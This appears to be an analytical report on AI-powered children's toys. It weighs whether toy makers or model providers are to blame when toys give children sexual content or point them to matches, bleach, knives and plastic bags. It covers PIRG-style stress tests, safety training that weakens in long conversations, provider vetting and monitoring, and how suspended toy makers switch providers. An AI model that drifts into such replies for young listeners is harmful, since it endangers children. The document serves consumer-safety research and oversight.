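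Kumma allows a closer comparison because FoloToy lets owners choose the model. The bear talked about sex when running GPT-4o, but it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) mentions the two failures together, as if one system had produced both. A parent who complained to OpenAI about the match instructions would have contacted the wrong company.

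FoloToy's bear gave unsuitable answers on models from two unrelated companies. This counts against FoloToy, because its product stayed the same when the model changed. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because both models were built for adults and may share the same weaknesses. The two failures also involved different questions, so we cannot tell from them which model was safer in the bear.

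Kumma's improvement is further evidence that a toy maker influences what its toy says. After FoloToy's safety audit, the bear did well in PIRG's 2026 tests. Alilo had a year to fix its bunny, but in 2026 the toy still gave advice on choosing "safe words" and told researchers where to find bleach and knives. Daily Voice quotes PIRG's conclusion: "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient." But FoloToy may also have changed the bear's model, and providers released better models during that year, so it is unclear how much of Kumma's improvement came from FoloToy's own safety work and how much from a better model.

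Contixo's cat is probably the clearest case of a toy maker's failure. In *An AI toy for 3-year-olds described gang rape*, Collier and Perlo (2026) explain that when reporters asked the cat about historical atrocities, it described how Soviet forces had shot their victims in the back of the head. An adult looking up the massacre would want that answer. The model worked as a reference tool, but Contixo had put it inside a plush cat and advertised "safe roleplay" for three-year-olds. A filter that blocked descriptions of rape and execution would have caught these replies, whichever model wrote them.

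### Guardrails that weaken as the conversation goes on

The main evidence against the models comes from long conversations. In PIRG's 2025 tests, when researchers raised sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three working toys tended to avoid the subject. The rocket often replied that it wasn't sure, and Miko 3 suggested asking a grown-up. Kumma usually gave a little information first. When asked about cocaine, it said the drug was harmful and then suggested talking about something fun.

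Kumma's answers changed later in a conversation. In one exchange, a researcher began with the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date, then mentioned "kink." The bear explained the idea, listed several practices and asked which sounded most fun. In other conversations, some an hour long, it became more graphic and introduced sexual scenarios that nobody had mentioned.

PIRG saw the same pattern a year later in toys from two other companies. The safeguards in GoLabs' $120 panda and Alilo's bunny became less reliable the longer the researchers talked to them. *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* reports that the breakdowns happened in conversations of 20 to 30 minutes. A weakness in the underlying models would explain the pattern more simply than several toy makers independently making the same mistake.

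OpenAI acknowledged such a weakness in August 2025, three months before the Kumma findings. In a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, the company said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." OpenAI therefore knew about the problem while toy makers were using its models.

Part of the explanation may be that a toy's server sends the earlier exchanges along with each new question. If a toy maker's system prompt is 200 words long and the conversation so far is 6,000, the instructions to be a gentle friend to a five-year-old make up about 3% of what the model reads. Much of the rest may be talk that has already drifted toward sex. It also includes the model's own replies, so each slightly unsuitable answer makes the next one less of a departure from what came before.

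A separate filter that checks each reply on its own should work as well on the fiftieth reply as on the first. If a toy refuses to discuss sex at the start but agrees half an hour later, its maker is probably relying on the model to refuse. The maker can fairly blame the provider for the model's weakness, but it also either chose to have no second safeguard or had one that didn't work.

Toy makers can also limit how much of a conversation the model sees. Miko 3 did not seem to remember anything from one question to the next. When a researcher told it his favorite color and then asked what it was, the robot could not answer, although it could remember a few exchanges in a separate "Let's Chat" mode. Its short memory gave it little chance to drift, but Murray and colleagues note that this may also have made the toy less engaging. A company that advertises its toy as a best friend has a commercial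 reason to give it a long memory, even though that exposes children to the model's tendency to drift.

Toys from at least four companies also told PIRG's researchers where to find plastic bags, which can suffocate a small child. The rocket, Miko 3 and Kumma did so in 2025, and Alilo's bunny did in 2026. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, reports that the Ebloma ILY yeti directed young children to plastic bags and batteries. The rocket and Miko 3 refused most other questions about dangerous objects, so their guardrails partly worked. Telling an adult where to find a plastic bag is normally harmless, so there is little reason for a model trained mainly to serve adults to refuse. Toy makers could add a rule about bags, but they would have to think of every other object that is dangerous only to toddlers.

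Common Sense Media similarly argues that gaps appear when a company trains an AI system on adult content and someone adds child-safety measures afterwards. The explanation is plausible, but the organization's tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 could not confirm it, because the researchers had only the finished toys and no versions without the added measures to compare them with.

In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI makes for minors, an "unacceptable risk." *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that some of its protections did not work as intended, and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. OpenAI controls the model, the instructions and the filters in this product, with no outside company between the model and the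 user. If it still cannot make all of them work for teenagers, a small company that rents the model will probably struggle to make it safe for preschoolers. The comparison has limits, because a teenager's chatbot has to discuss far more than a toy bear does.

Speech recognition can also cause faults, independently of the language model and the toy maker's instructions. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO," the abbreviation of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. This happened to several researchers, even when they had set the user's age to five. A better language model would not have prevented the mistake, though a filter might have. Tangermann reports that some toys in NBC's tests switched from English to Mandarin without warning and others had trouble spelling "apple." Either a model or a toy maker's settings could cause those faults.

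### Adults asking a child's questions

PIRG tested its 2025 toys without any children, so adults chose every word said to the toys, though PIRG consulted experts in developmental psychology, who supported its approach. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to mention "kink," and that the researcher kept pressing sexual topics in the most explicit conversation. PIRG responds in its December report that children pick up such words at school or from older siblings, and that a toy should not be able to hold a sexually explicit conversation at all.

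How hard a tester pushes can change the result. Curio's rocket did well in PIRG's tests, but Murray and colleagues mention a New York Times article in which a reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns. That took more aggressive questioning, and Murray and colleagues doubt that a young child could do the same. Tangermann's two articles on the Contixo cat differ in how they treat the testers' prompting. The first says the cat was "eagerly describing" atrocities, while the second says that testers could easily coax it into doing so. The second is fairer, since the reporters had raised the subject.

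Children may use these toys differently from adult testers. University of Washington researchers brought eight children to campus to play with AI toys (UW News, *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy*, 2026). *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys* (Schlosser, 2026) describes how the children began with curious, introductory questions but soon became frustrated and then openly hostile. A child who loses patience after five minutes will never reach the point where the guardrails weaken, but an angry child may say things to a toy that no adult tester thought to try. Eight children are too few to establish what is typical, and a child alone at bedtime may be more patient than one in a group.

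Common Sense Media's researchers rated 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable, but their tests deliberately included sensitive subjects, so the figure does not show how often a child would hear something unsuitable in ordinary use. The rating covers risky advice, unsafe roleplay and poor emotional boundaries as well as sex and drugs. Common Sense Media compares the figure with the 4% of parents who reported that a toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the 27% is a share of replies and the 4% is a share of parents.

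Some worrying exchanges would pass a test that checks only for forbidden content. *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* describes a plush toy that told a cybersecurity researcher to talk to an adult, which is the kind of reply most guardrails are designed to produce. When he said he had no adults to talk to, the toy offered to be his friend. That offer contains nothing explicit, but a lonely child might take it as a reason to stop looking for help.

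Even a good result is less reliable when it comes from only a few conversations, because a model's replies are partly random and a toy can pass by luck. If a toy bear fails in one of every 20 long conversations, a tester who holds ten has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure. But if thousands of families own the bear, hundreds of children could still encounter one.

### Swapping the model, then the guardrails

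An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would run one toy's system prompt and filter with several different models, then run one model with the prompts and filters of several different toys. The provider's work matters more if the failure rate changes mostly with the model, and the toy maker's matters more if it changes mostly with the prompt and filter.

The simplest version uses two models and two sets of guardrails, which makes four combinations. The failure rates below are invented to illustrate how to read the results.

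| | Careful toy maker's guardrails | Careless toy maker's guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% of conversations go wrong | 40% |
| Model B | 4% | 60% |

In this example, better guardrails reduce failures by 38 percentage points with Model A and by 56 with Model B. A better model reduces them by 2 points in the careful company's toy and by 20 in the careless one's. The toy maker's work would matter more overall, but the provider's work would still matter a great deal to children with toys from careless companies. Researchers need to test every combination of model and guardrails because a single average would not show this difference.

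The researchers would need many conversations for each combination. At 200 per combination, the simplest version takes 800 conversations, or about 267 hours of talking aloud if each lasts 20 minutes. They could send text directly to the server instead, which is much faster. They should test the speech recognition separately, given Miko's trouble with its own name.

Long conversations make the test harder to design. If the "child" reads from a fixed script, the lines soon stop making sense because each model replies differently. If a human tester improvises, the tester may push one model harder than another. The researchers could have another AI model play the child, using the same instructions every time, with those instructions based on recordings of children talking to toys. They should also ask the same dangerous question at the start and again after half an hour, when they should ask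 it once with the earlier conversation included and once without it. That would show how much of the weakening comes from how the model handles a long history, which a toy maker could avoid by giving the toy a shorter memory.

It would also help to save each reply before and after it passes through the filter. If the model produces an explicit answer and the filter blocks it, the toy looks safe only because of the toy maker's filter. The test could still be unfair, because a toy maker may have written its prompt for a particular model, and the same prompt may work badly with another. The researchers could let each company adjust its prompt for every model before the test begins.

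Anyone who runs FoloToy's software could do the first half of this today. The second half is harder for outsiders because toy makers keep their prompts and filters private. A regulator that can demand documents could get both, and a model provider already receives the prompts.

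## Can a model provider know who is building a toy and what it says

A model provider can most easily find out what a customer is building by asking when the customer opens an account. For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, PIRG tested which providers ask. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the researchers signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

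### What five providers asked

PIRG tried signing up with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. The first four asked "no substantive vetting questions," as Landymore reports, and required only basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

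The finding is most awkward for Google, which forbids children's products on the Gemini API. Google could enforce that ban by asking one question at sign-up, but it did not ask, even when the company had "Toy" in its name. PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, and more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use models from OpenAI, which allows toys on conditions. Da Costa writes that ChatGPT powers those 20-plus toys, but PIRG could count only what sellers advertised.

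PIRG tested how a customer gets access, but a provider could still check on that customer later. A mock bear with no buyers sends very little traffic, so a provider would have almost nothing to monitor. The study also leaves open what Anthropic does with the answers it collects. If nobody follows up when a customer ticks the box for minors, the question protects children only by making a careless developer stop and think.

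None of the other four providers appears to have announced a similar question since March. OpenAI's newer approval rule covers companies that resell direct access to its models, not toy makers.

### The partnership with Mattel

OpenAI knew that Mattel makes toys. According to Fortune (2025), the companies began introductory talks in late 2024 and announced their partnership in June 2025. OpenAI therefore had months to ask who the products were for and how Mattel would test them.

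But a model provider can know about a product without controlling it. Mattel's Josh Silverman told Fortune that Mattel remained in full control of the products. Unless the contract gives OpenAI a veto, it may be able to do little more about a bad Mattel toy than about any other company's. It could advise, warn or withdraw the model.

The partnership has so far been a poor test of whether closer contact makes toys safer, because its first product has been delayed. In the June announcement, Mattel expected to reveal a product by the end of 2025, but in December it told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that it had nothing planned for the holidays. The following month Senator Padilla, who wrote California's ban on AI toys, wrote to both companies to ask how they would test the products, when they would release them and whether regulators could see them first. The letter, published by the California State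 Senate (2026), also mentioned the Kumma tests. Public Citizen's *AI During the Holiday* also connects Kumma to Mattel's plans, pointing out that FoloToy had used the same family of models that Mattel planned to use.

Mattel told Axios that it was aiming its first product at families and older customers because OpenAI's developer interface supports only people aged 13 and over. But OpenAI's published terms set no such minimum for a customer's product. Mattel was either describing a condition of its own deal or reading OpenAI's rules more strictly than OpenAI applies them.

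OpenAI could not hold months of talks with every toy maker, since China alone has thousands. For most, it has to rely on what they disclose at sign-up and what it can learn from their traffic.

### What the traffic gives away

A provider has the conversation, the system prompt, the customer's payment details and the network address of the server that sent each request. It does not see the toy, the box or the shop listing, and it knows the child's age only if the toy maker or the child mentions it.

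Toy makers often say in the system prompt that the user is a small child, because the model needs this information to sound right. FoloToy's sample prompt asks for language suited to five-year-olds. A provider could search system prompts for similar phrases. The search would also turn up novelists, teachers and parents writing bedtime stories, but few of them send the same prompt thousands of times a day. The provider could filter them out on that basis and ask the remaining account holders what they are building.

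A toy maker could avoid detection by leaving children out of its prompt, but the toy would be worse because the model would talk to a four-year-old as if to an adult. The search would therefore work best on companies that have made some effort to suit their toy to children. It would tend to miss companies that use only a generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", and their toys may need checking most.

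A provider can review a toy's past conversations only for as long as it keeps them. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API requests and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though customers with its approval could keep their content out of those logs. SpaceXSI requires customers to send personal data through a service that keeps no logs. An automatic check can still label text as it passes through such a service, but nobody can read it afterward. If a parent finds a disturbing exchange six weeks after it happened, the provider may have no record to compare with the parent's account.

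Toy makers have good reason to ask for short retention, because children tell their toys private things. A provider could still learn something by storing only the number of alarms each account sets off, without the conversations.

### Replies that are fine for adults

OpenAI has not described in detail the classifiers it runs to help protect minors, but its public moderation tool gives some idea of what such classifiers detect. The tool scores text for sexual content, sexual content involving minors, harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. These categories suit a service where the main risk is a user who wants to do something wrong.

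These categories don't fit the ways toys fail very well. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Daily Voice reports, GoLabs' panda introduced its instructions for lighting a match by saying that "it's important to do it safely to avoid accidents or burns." When a researcher asked about plastic bags, Alilo's bunny said that people often keep them under the kitchen sink and added, "Let's try checking those spots." A classifier trained to find abuse would probably let both replies through, which would be correct if an adult had asked.

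Even the bunny's sexual answers might get past a provider's classifier. *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* quotes the bunny telling PIRG's researchers in 2025 that every type of kink is about "mutual consent, communication, and respect." A health website for adults could print that sentence. A classifier might label it as sexual, but that alone doesn't establish a breach, because many services can lawfully discuss sex with adults. To recognize the breach, the classifier would also need the information that the listener is a child, which would probably be in the system prompt, if it is available at all.

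The toy maker can run its own check. According to Landymore, FoloToy told PIRG that it did not use OpenAI's filters and had developed its own moderation system. A company that knows its users are four years old could in principle build a better filter than OpenAI's general one, but Kumma's conversations in 2025 suggest that FoloToy had not done so.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its tests. OpenAI did not say that its own monitoring had picked up the bear's conversations earlier. OpenAI's technology was also in other AI toys at the time, including the robot pet Loona, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

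### How many false alarms?

A provider could build a stricter classifier to flag anything unsuitable for a four-year-old. But unsuitable replies from toys are a tiny part of everything a large provider's models write, so even an accurate classifier would mostly raise false alarms (the base-rate problem).

Suppose a provider's models write 100 million replies a day, of which 100,000 come from toys, and that one toy reply in 1,000 is unsuitable. That makes 100 bad toy replies a day. The classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

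| | Classifier runs on all traffic | Classifier runs only on known toy accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies checked per day | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Bad toy replies caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | About 1,000,000 | 999 |
| Real problems among the alarms | About 1 in 10,500 | About 1 in 12 |
| Staff needed, at one minute per alarm and eight hours a day | About 2,080 | 3 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, so the saving of more than 2,000 salaries comes from knowing which accounts belong to toys. The 1% flag rate is also too low for the first column, because adults often ask about knives, medicines and sex, and a classifier built for four-year-olds would flag far more of their conversations.

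This is the best practical argument for the list of children's products that Cross wants providers to keep. Without the list, a provider has to choose between a loose classifier that misses the match instructions and a strict one that flags more than its staff can review.

Even with the list, the provider can compare how many alarms each toy sets off instead of reading every one. A toy that produces 10,000 replies a day and never says anything unsuitable would still set off about 100 false alarms. If 1% of its replies were unsuitable, it would set off about 194 alarms, a difference that would be obvious within a day or two. The counts would show the provider which toy to look at first, but someone would still have to read a sample, since a toy that tells a lot of pirate stories might set off more alarms than one that teaches counting.

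If staff don't review a flagged reply until the next morning, the child has already heard it. A provider could block flagged replies automatically, but in this example that would also block 999 harmless replies a day across all its toy customers, or about 1% of what the toys say. Many parents would probably accept that.

### The bunny that OpenAI could not place

All of this assumes that the provider can connect a toy to an account. Alilo's bunny, which the company advertised as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is the best public example of how hard that can be. When PIRG published the bunny's sexual answers in December 2025, Ars Technica asked OpenAI about Alilo. OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API activity from its domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo was sending traffic through OpenAI's API.

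OpenAI has not said publicly what it found. The bunny was still on sale eleven months later, when it failed PIRG's tests again. PIRG's results do not show which model the bunny was using by then, so the second failure may not have involved OpenAI.

OpenAI's reply to Ars Technica is less reassuring than it sounds, because API traffic normally comes from a rented server and carries a key, and neither has to show a link to the toy maker's website. At least four situations would be consistent with the reply.

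| Possible situation | What OpenAI would see | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Alilo has an account under another name | The conversations, under a name it does not recognize | OpenAI, if it can match a conversation to the toy |
| A contractor or toy platform holds the account | The conversations, mixed with those of other products | The contractor or platform |
| Alilo rents the model through Microsoft's Azure | Not the conversations | Microsoft |
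| The bunny runs on a different model | Nothing | Alilo, or whoever supplies that model |

OpenAI could narrow these down by having an employee buy one of the bunnies, say an unusual sentence to it, such as "my purple walrus keeps nine umbrellas in the bath," note the time, and search that day's API traffic for the sentence. A match would show which account the toy uses. If there were no match, the toy would probably be using Azure, another company's model, or an account whose content OpenAI does not keep. The employee should try several sentences, because the speech recognition might get some words wrong. At the bunny's price, buying 20 toys that claim to use OpenAI would cost about $1,700. OpenAI may have already done something like this, but if so, it has not published the result.

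The arrangement in the second row of the table could be a problem even for a provider that vets its customers carefully. If a platform runs the conversations of 40 brands through one key, the provider has only the platform as a customer. It could suspend the platform over a problem with one toy, but that would also cut off the other 39 brands. To act against only that toy, it would need the platform to label each product's traffic and disclose which brand it belongs to. OpenAI could make that a condition of access.

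### Claims that nobody outside can check

Parents and testers have a harder time than OpenAI finding out which model a toy uses. They can record what the toy sends over the home network, but the toy usually connects only to its maker's server, and they can't observe the connection from that server to the model. Asking the toy is also unreliable, because the toy maker can use a system prompt to give the model any name, and models sometimes misidentify themselves even without such an instruction.

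A seller can therefore falsely name a well-known AI model in a listing with little risk that a customer will find out. A claim that was accurate when the toy maker wrote it can also become false a month later if the model on the server changes.

Other claims are ambiguous. OpenAI has released some open-weight models, so a toy maker could download one and truthfully advertise "OpenAI technology" while OpenAI could neither see the toy's conversations nor cut off the toy maker's access. Landymore suggests this may be why FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's models after OpenAI said it had revoked the company's access. Even if so, FoloToy's claim would be inaccurate, because it named GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has not released as an open-weight model.

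Cross told Landymore that the public has an interest in knowing which model a product uses. A provider could serve that interest by publishing a list of the toys that use its models, or at least by confirming or denying a toy maker's claim to use one when a parent asks. Customer confidentiality carries little weight as an objection when the toy maker has already named the provider in a shop listing, because confirming the claim would reveal nothing the toy maker wanted to hide.

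Providers have a commercial reason to investigate false claims that a toy uses their model. If a toy that runs on another model says something vile to a child, the provider named on the toy's listing gets the bad press. But a provider that investigates may find that the claim is true, and then it can no longer say it did not know about the toy.

### Checks that already exist for other uses

Model providers and cloud hosts already check some customers much more closely than they check toy makers. OpenAI requires approval for national security and law enforcement work, and it holds identity documents for some users. In 2025 it began asking organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before they could use certain advanced models. That November, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, and OpenAI listed government IDs among the kinds of data the attacker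 had not obtained. Since 2022, Microsoft has required companies that want facial recognition from its cloud service to apply and explain how they will use it.

A passport scan lets OpenAI confirm that a real person is behind an account, and makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a suspension, but it doesn't show that the person is making a toy bear. A well-known company with valid documents can still build a toy that talks about bondage. Microsoft's use checks would suit toys better, because the risk comes from the product and its users.

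A provider also has to keep checking how developers use its model after they open an account. A developer may sign up to build a homework app for teenagers and then, without having lied, add a plush toy version for preschoolers a year later. The provider could ask again every year, and whenever a search of developers' system prompts suggests that a product now talks to small children.

Retailers are now ahead of model providers in screening AI toys. In December, Amazon announced screening for these toys of a kind it might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). A model provider could ask toy makers for evidence that they had passed a similar check before allowing them more than a small number of test conversations. The provider would get outside testing without hiring testers, but it would also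 miss whatever the retailer's check missed. A company could still develop a prototype within the test limit. It would need a larger allowance to sell thousands of toys, so the provider would learn about the toy before it reached most children.

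## What happens when a provider cuts a toy maker off

OpenAI suspended FoloToy one day after PIRG published its findings on the Kumma bear. The suspension is the best-known case of a model provider punishing a toy maker, but the public still cannot tell how long it lasted or which model the bear used afterwards.

### Kumma's year

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund published its report on November 13, 2025. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, its AI teddy bear. On November 14, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG by email that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies," according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy then told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and was auditing the whole range for safety. Its chief executive told CNN the same, as reported in *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (November 19, 2025).

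FoloToy announced on Monday, November 24, four days before Black Friday, that its toys were back on sale. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the company said it had spent a "full week" on review and testing, strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud service. No one outside FoloToy has confirmed what the review involved.

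Kumma certainly went back on sale, but the headline's claim that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access is uncertain. The claim is based on FoloToy's web portal, where owners choose a model for the bear and where two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had appeared. Neither company answered when Futurism asked whether OpenAI had restored access. Over the following year, the evidence about which model Kumma used became harder to reconcile.

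| Date | Model or service | Basis for the claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | GPT-4o by default, with others available | PIRG's tests and FoloToy's settings | None serious, since OpenAI then suspended the company |
| Late November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Options in FoloToy's portal | Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access |
| Late November 2025 | Coze, a ByteDance platform for building chatbots | FoloToy's website, according to press reports | Coze is a platform, so its name does not identify the model |
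| March 2026 | GPT-5.1 | FoloToy's own claim | OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked |
| November 2026 | Unclear | PIRG's new tests | The bear behaved better, but PIRG could not tell why |

The report that FoloToy switched to Coze comes from Particle News' *AI teddy bear returns to sale as confusion grows*, which summarizes articles by AFP and the South China Morning Post. The switch is plausible because FoloToy needed a new supplier quickly and its software makes changing suppliers easy. But FoloToy could have used Coze for some toys or countries and something else for the rest.

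OpenAI and FoloToy could both have been telling the truth in March. FoloToy might have been getting GPT-5.1 through an intermediary such as Microsoft's Azure, while OpenAI was referring only to the account it had closed. Landymore thinks it more than possible that FoloToy opened a new account under another name, given how little OpenAI asked when PIRG signed up. FoloToy may also have left GPT-5.1 on the menu after it stopped working, and a parent who picks it cannot tell which model answers.

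This affects who deserves credit for the safer bear. Landymore argued in November 2025 that FoloToy seemed to have achieved most of its overhaul by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If OpenAI never restored access and FoloToy found no way around the suspension, that explanation is wrong, and the improvement came from FoloToy's own safeguards or another company's model. Landymore's December article stated as fact that Kumma was running GPT-5 models, but OpenAI's later statement contradicts this.

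### Three other customers

OpenAI has also acted against a game company, a Chinese technology giant and a hobbyist with a gun.

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the startup Latitude, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to continue whatever story a player typed. In 2021 OpenAI's monitoring detected players generating sexual stories about children, and OpenAI told Latitude to stop this content. Latitude introduced a filter that April. The filter also blocked innocent stories, and players were angry to learn that employees might read their private stories. Latitude kept its access at the time and later moved the game to other companies' models.

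In December 2023 The Verge reported, from leaked internal documents, that ByteDance had secretly used OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of developing a rival model, which OpenAI's terms forbid. According to The Decoder, ByteDance employees had discussed hiding the evidence through "data desensitization." OpenAI suspended the account while it investigated. ByteDance told AI Business that it used the API only "to a very limited extent" (*TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI's API to Build Rival Models*).

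In January 2025, OpenAI cut off API access for a hobbyist who had connected a motorized rifle to its API so that the gun would aim and fire on spoken commands. OpenAI said it had identified the violation itself and told the builder to stop before reporters asked, though videos of the gun were already circulating online.

| Customer | Trigger | Who found the problem | Delay | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
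| Latitude, 2021 | Players' sexual stories about children | OpenAI's monitoring | Unknown; the game had used GPT-3 since 2020 | Demand to stop the content | A filter that also blocked innocent stories; later a change of models |
| ByteDance, 2023 | Use of the API to build a rival model | The Verge, from leaked documents | Soon after publication | Suspension during an investigation | ByteDance also had GPT-4 through Azure |
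| Gun builder, 2025 | A rifle that obeyed spoken commands | OpenAI, by its own account | Unknown; videos were already public | Loss of access | The builder could no longer use OpenAI's API |
| FoloToy, 2025 | Kumma's conversations | PIRG | One day after publication | Suspension | About 10 days without sales, an audit, and better test results a year later |

Landymore's criticism that OpenAI is "reactive rather than proactive" fits the FoloToy and ByteDance cases much better than the AI Dungeon case. Sexual stories about children are illegal or forbidden almost everywhere, so OpenAI could look for them without knowing anything about the customer. OpenAI had to know that the listener might be a child before it could object to Kumma's replies.

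Four cases can't establish how often OpenAI finds problems by itself. The public mostly hears about a suspension when a journalist or campaigner was already involved, and OpenAI may quietly suspend many other developers. All four cases involve OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how Google or Anthropic would treat a toy maker.

The one-day delay in FoloToy's case understates how long OpenAI took to respond to Kumma's sexual conversations with PIRG's researchers, because it is measured from PIRG's report. The conversations took place before November 13, and GPT-4o wrote the sexual ones.

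### The bears already in children's bedrooms

Amazon's removal of AI toys in late 2026, described in International Business Times UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026), affected only new purchases. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy did not affect the listings, but it could have silenced every bear that relied on FoloToy's OpenAI account.

It is unclear whether Kumma bears in people's homes stopped talking. That would have depended on how each family had set up its bear. A bear on the default setting would have had no replies to play until FoloToy connected it to another model. A bear set to Mistral's model could have kept talking, even though that model had explained how to light a match. An owner who ran FoloToy's software at home with a personal OpenAI key would have been using a separate account, which the suspension of FoloToy would not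 have affected.

A toy that stops talking is much better for a four-year-old than one that talks about bondage, but a family that paid $99 for a talking bear loses what it paid for through no fault of its own. FoloToy was also introducing a $4.90 monthly subscription when PIRG tested the bear, so some families could end up paying for a toy that no longer talks. OpenAI can't warn them because it doesn't know who they are. FoloToy could warn them through its app, but a company in the middle of a scandal may not want to explain why the bear stopped talking.

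A sudden suspension can also make toys more dangerous for a while. Suppose a toy maker loses access to its model on a Friday afternoon and thousands of toys stop answering. Parents complain, and an engineer connects the server to another provider that evening. The toys are talking again, but with a model that nobody has tested in them and a prompt written for the old one. Families may notice only a short outage. A toy maker that can switch quickly is hurt less by the suspension, but it is also less likely to test the replacement.

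### Where suspended companies go

ByteDance's case illustrates that a company can have many routes to the same model. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account, and about six weeks later, in January 2024, Market Realist's *Bytedance Launches Four Generative AI Apps Fueled by OpenAI's GPT* (2024) reported that four ByteDance apps for users outside China, including Coze, ran on OpenAI's technology.

FoloToy may therefore have left OpenAI for a platform that had itself run on OpenAI's models. The 2024 report doesn't show which models Coze was using by November 2025, or which one it used for Kumma. But OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy and FoloToy's move to Coze don't together prove that the bear stopped using an OpenAI model. To make a suspension effective, OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft and every platform that resells its models to refuse the same toy maker.

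Developers also move quickly to other companies' models. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 temporarily. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that lets users switch freely among more than 400 models, reached 25 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in the last week of June. The suspension wasn't the only cause, since Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times after February. OpenRouter's users are mainly engineers, who find switching easier than most people would, but a toy maker that runs its own server also employs engineers.

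A toy maker's next provider may not know that the last one cut it off. OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy, and Mistral or ByteDance could read about it in the news. If OpenAI suspended a toy maker that no consumer group had tested, another provider would probably never hear of it, and would treat a company with a record of unsafe toys like any other new customer.

Suspension also affects toy makers most when they are easy to identify. OpenAI knew which account belonged to FoloToy, but when reporters asked about Alilo's bunny, OpenAI could not match any account to the company. If toy makers conclude that an account in a contractor's name is safer than one in their own, suspensions will make it harder for providers to find other bad toys.

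### What the suspension achieved

The suspension still seems to have worked. FoloToy went from withdrawing one toy to withdrawing all of them at about the time OpenAI acted. This would make sense if all its toys depended on the same account, since losing it would have left the company with no working toys to sell. Combs (2025) reports that the company then audited its products and changed Kumma. The bear did better in tests in 2026.

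R.J. Cross of PIRG welcomed both companies' response in November 2025 but called the removal of one product "far from a systemic fix." I think she was right on both counts. FoloToy faced terrible publicity and lost its model in the same two days, so nobody can tell how much each affected it. Alilo didn't fix its bunny after similar publicity, which is slight evidence that publicity alone is not enough, though OpenAI may have acted against Alilo too.

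The audit may also have been less thorough than "end-to-end" suggests. A week is long enough to do useful work. Five testers working eight hours a day for seven days could hold 840 conversations of 20 minutes each. But if the company sells ten toys and offers five models for each, they have 50 combinations to test and only about 17 conversations for each one, too few to rule out an occasional failure. (These numbers are invented, since FoloToy has not said how many people tested its toys or how many conversations they held.)

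OpenAI could have made the audit more useful by setting conditions for restoring FoloToy's access. It cited its general rule protecting minors, but did not publish which conversations had broken the rule, how long the suspension would last or what FoloToy had to fix. OpenAI promises in its standard contract to help restore access after a verified fix, yet FoloToy was still cut off months after announcing its fixes. OpenAI may have examined the bear and rejected it, or FoloToy may never have asked to have its access restored, and the difference would matter to a parent deciding whether to buy the bear.

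### Smaller penalties, and public ones

OpenAI's treatment of Latitude is a precedent for penalties short of suspension. OpenAI's demand led to a filter, and players could keep using the game while Latitude worked on the problem. The filter's false alarms annoyed adults who were paying to write their own stories. An overly strict filter does much less harm in a toy bear, which is still a good toy even if it wrongly refuses to discuss pirates.

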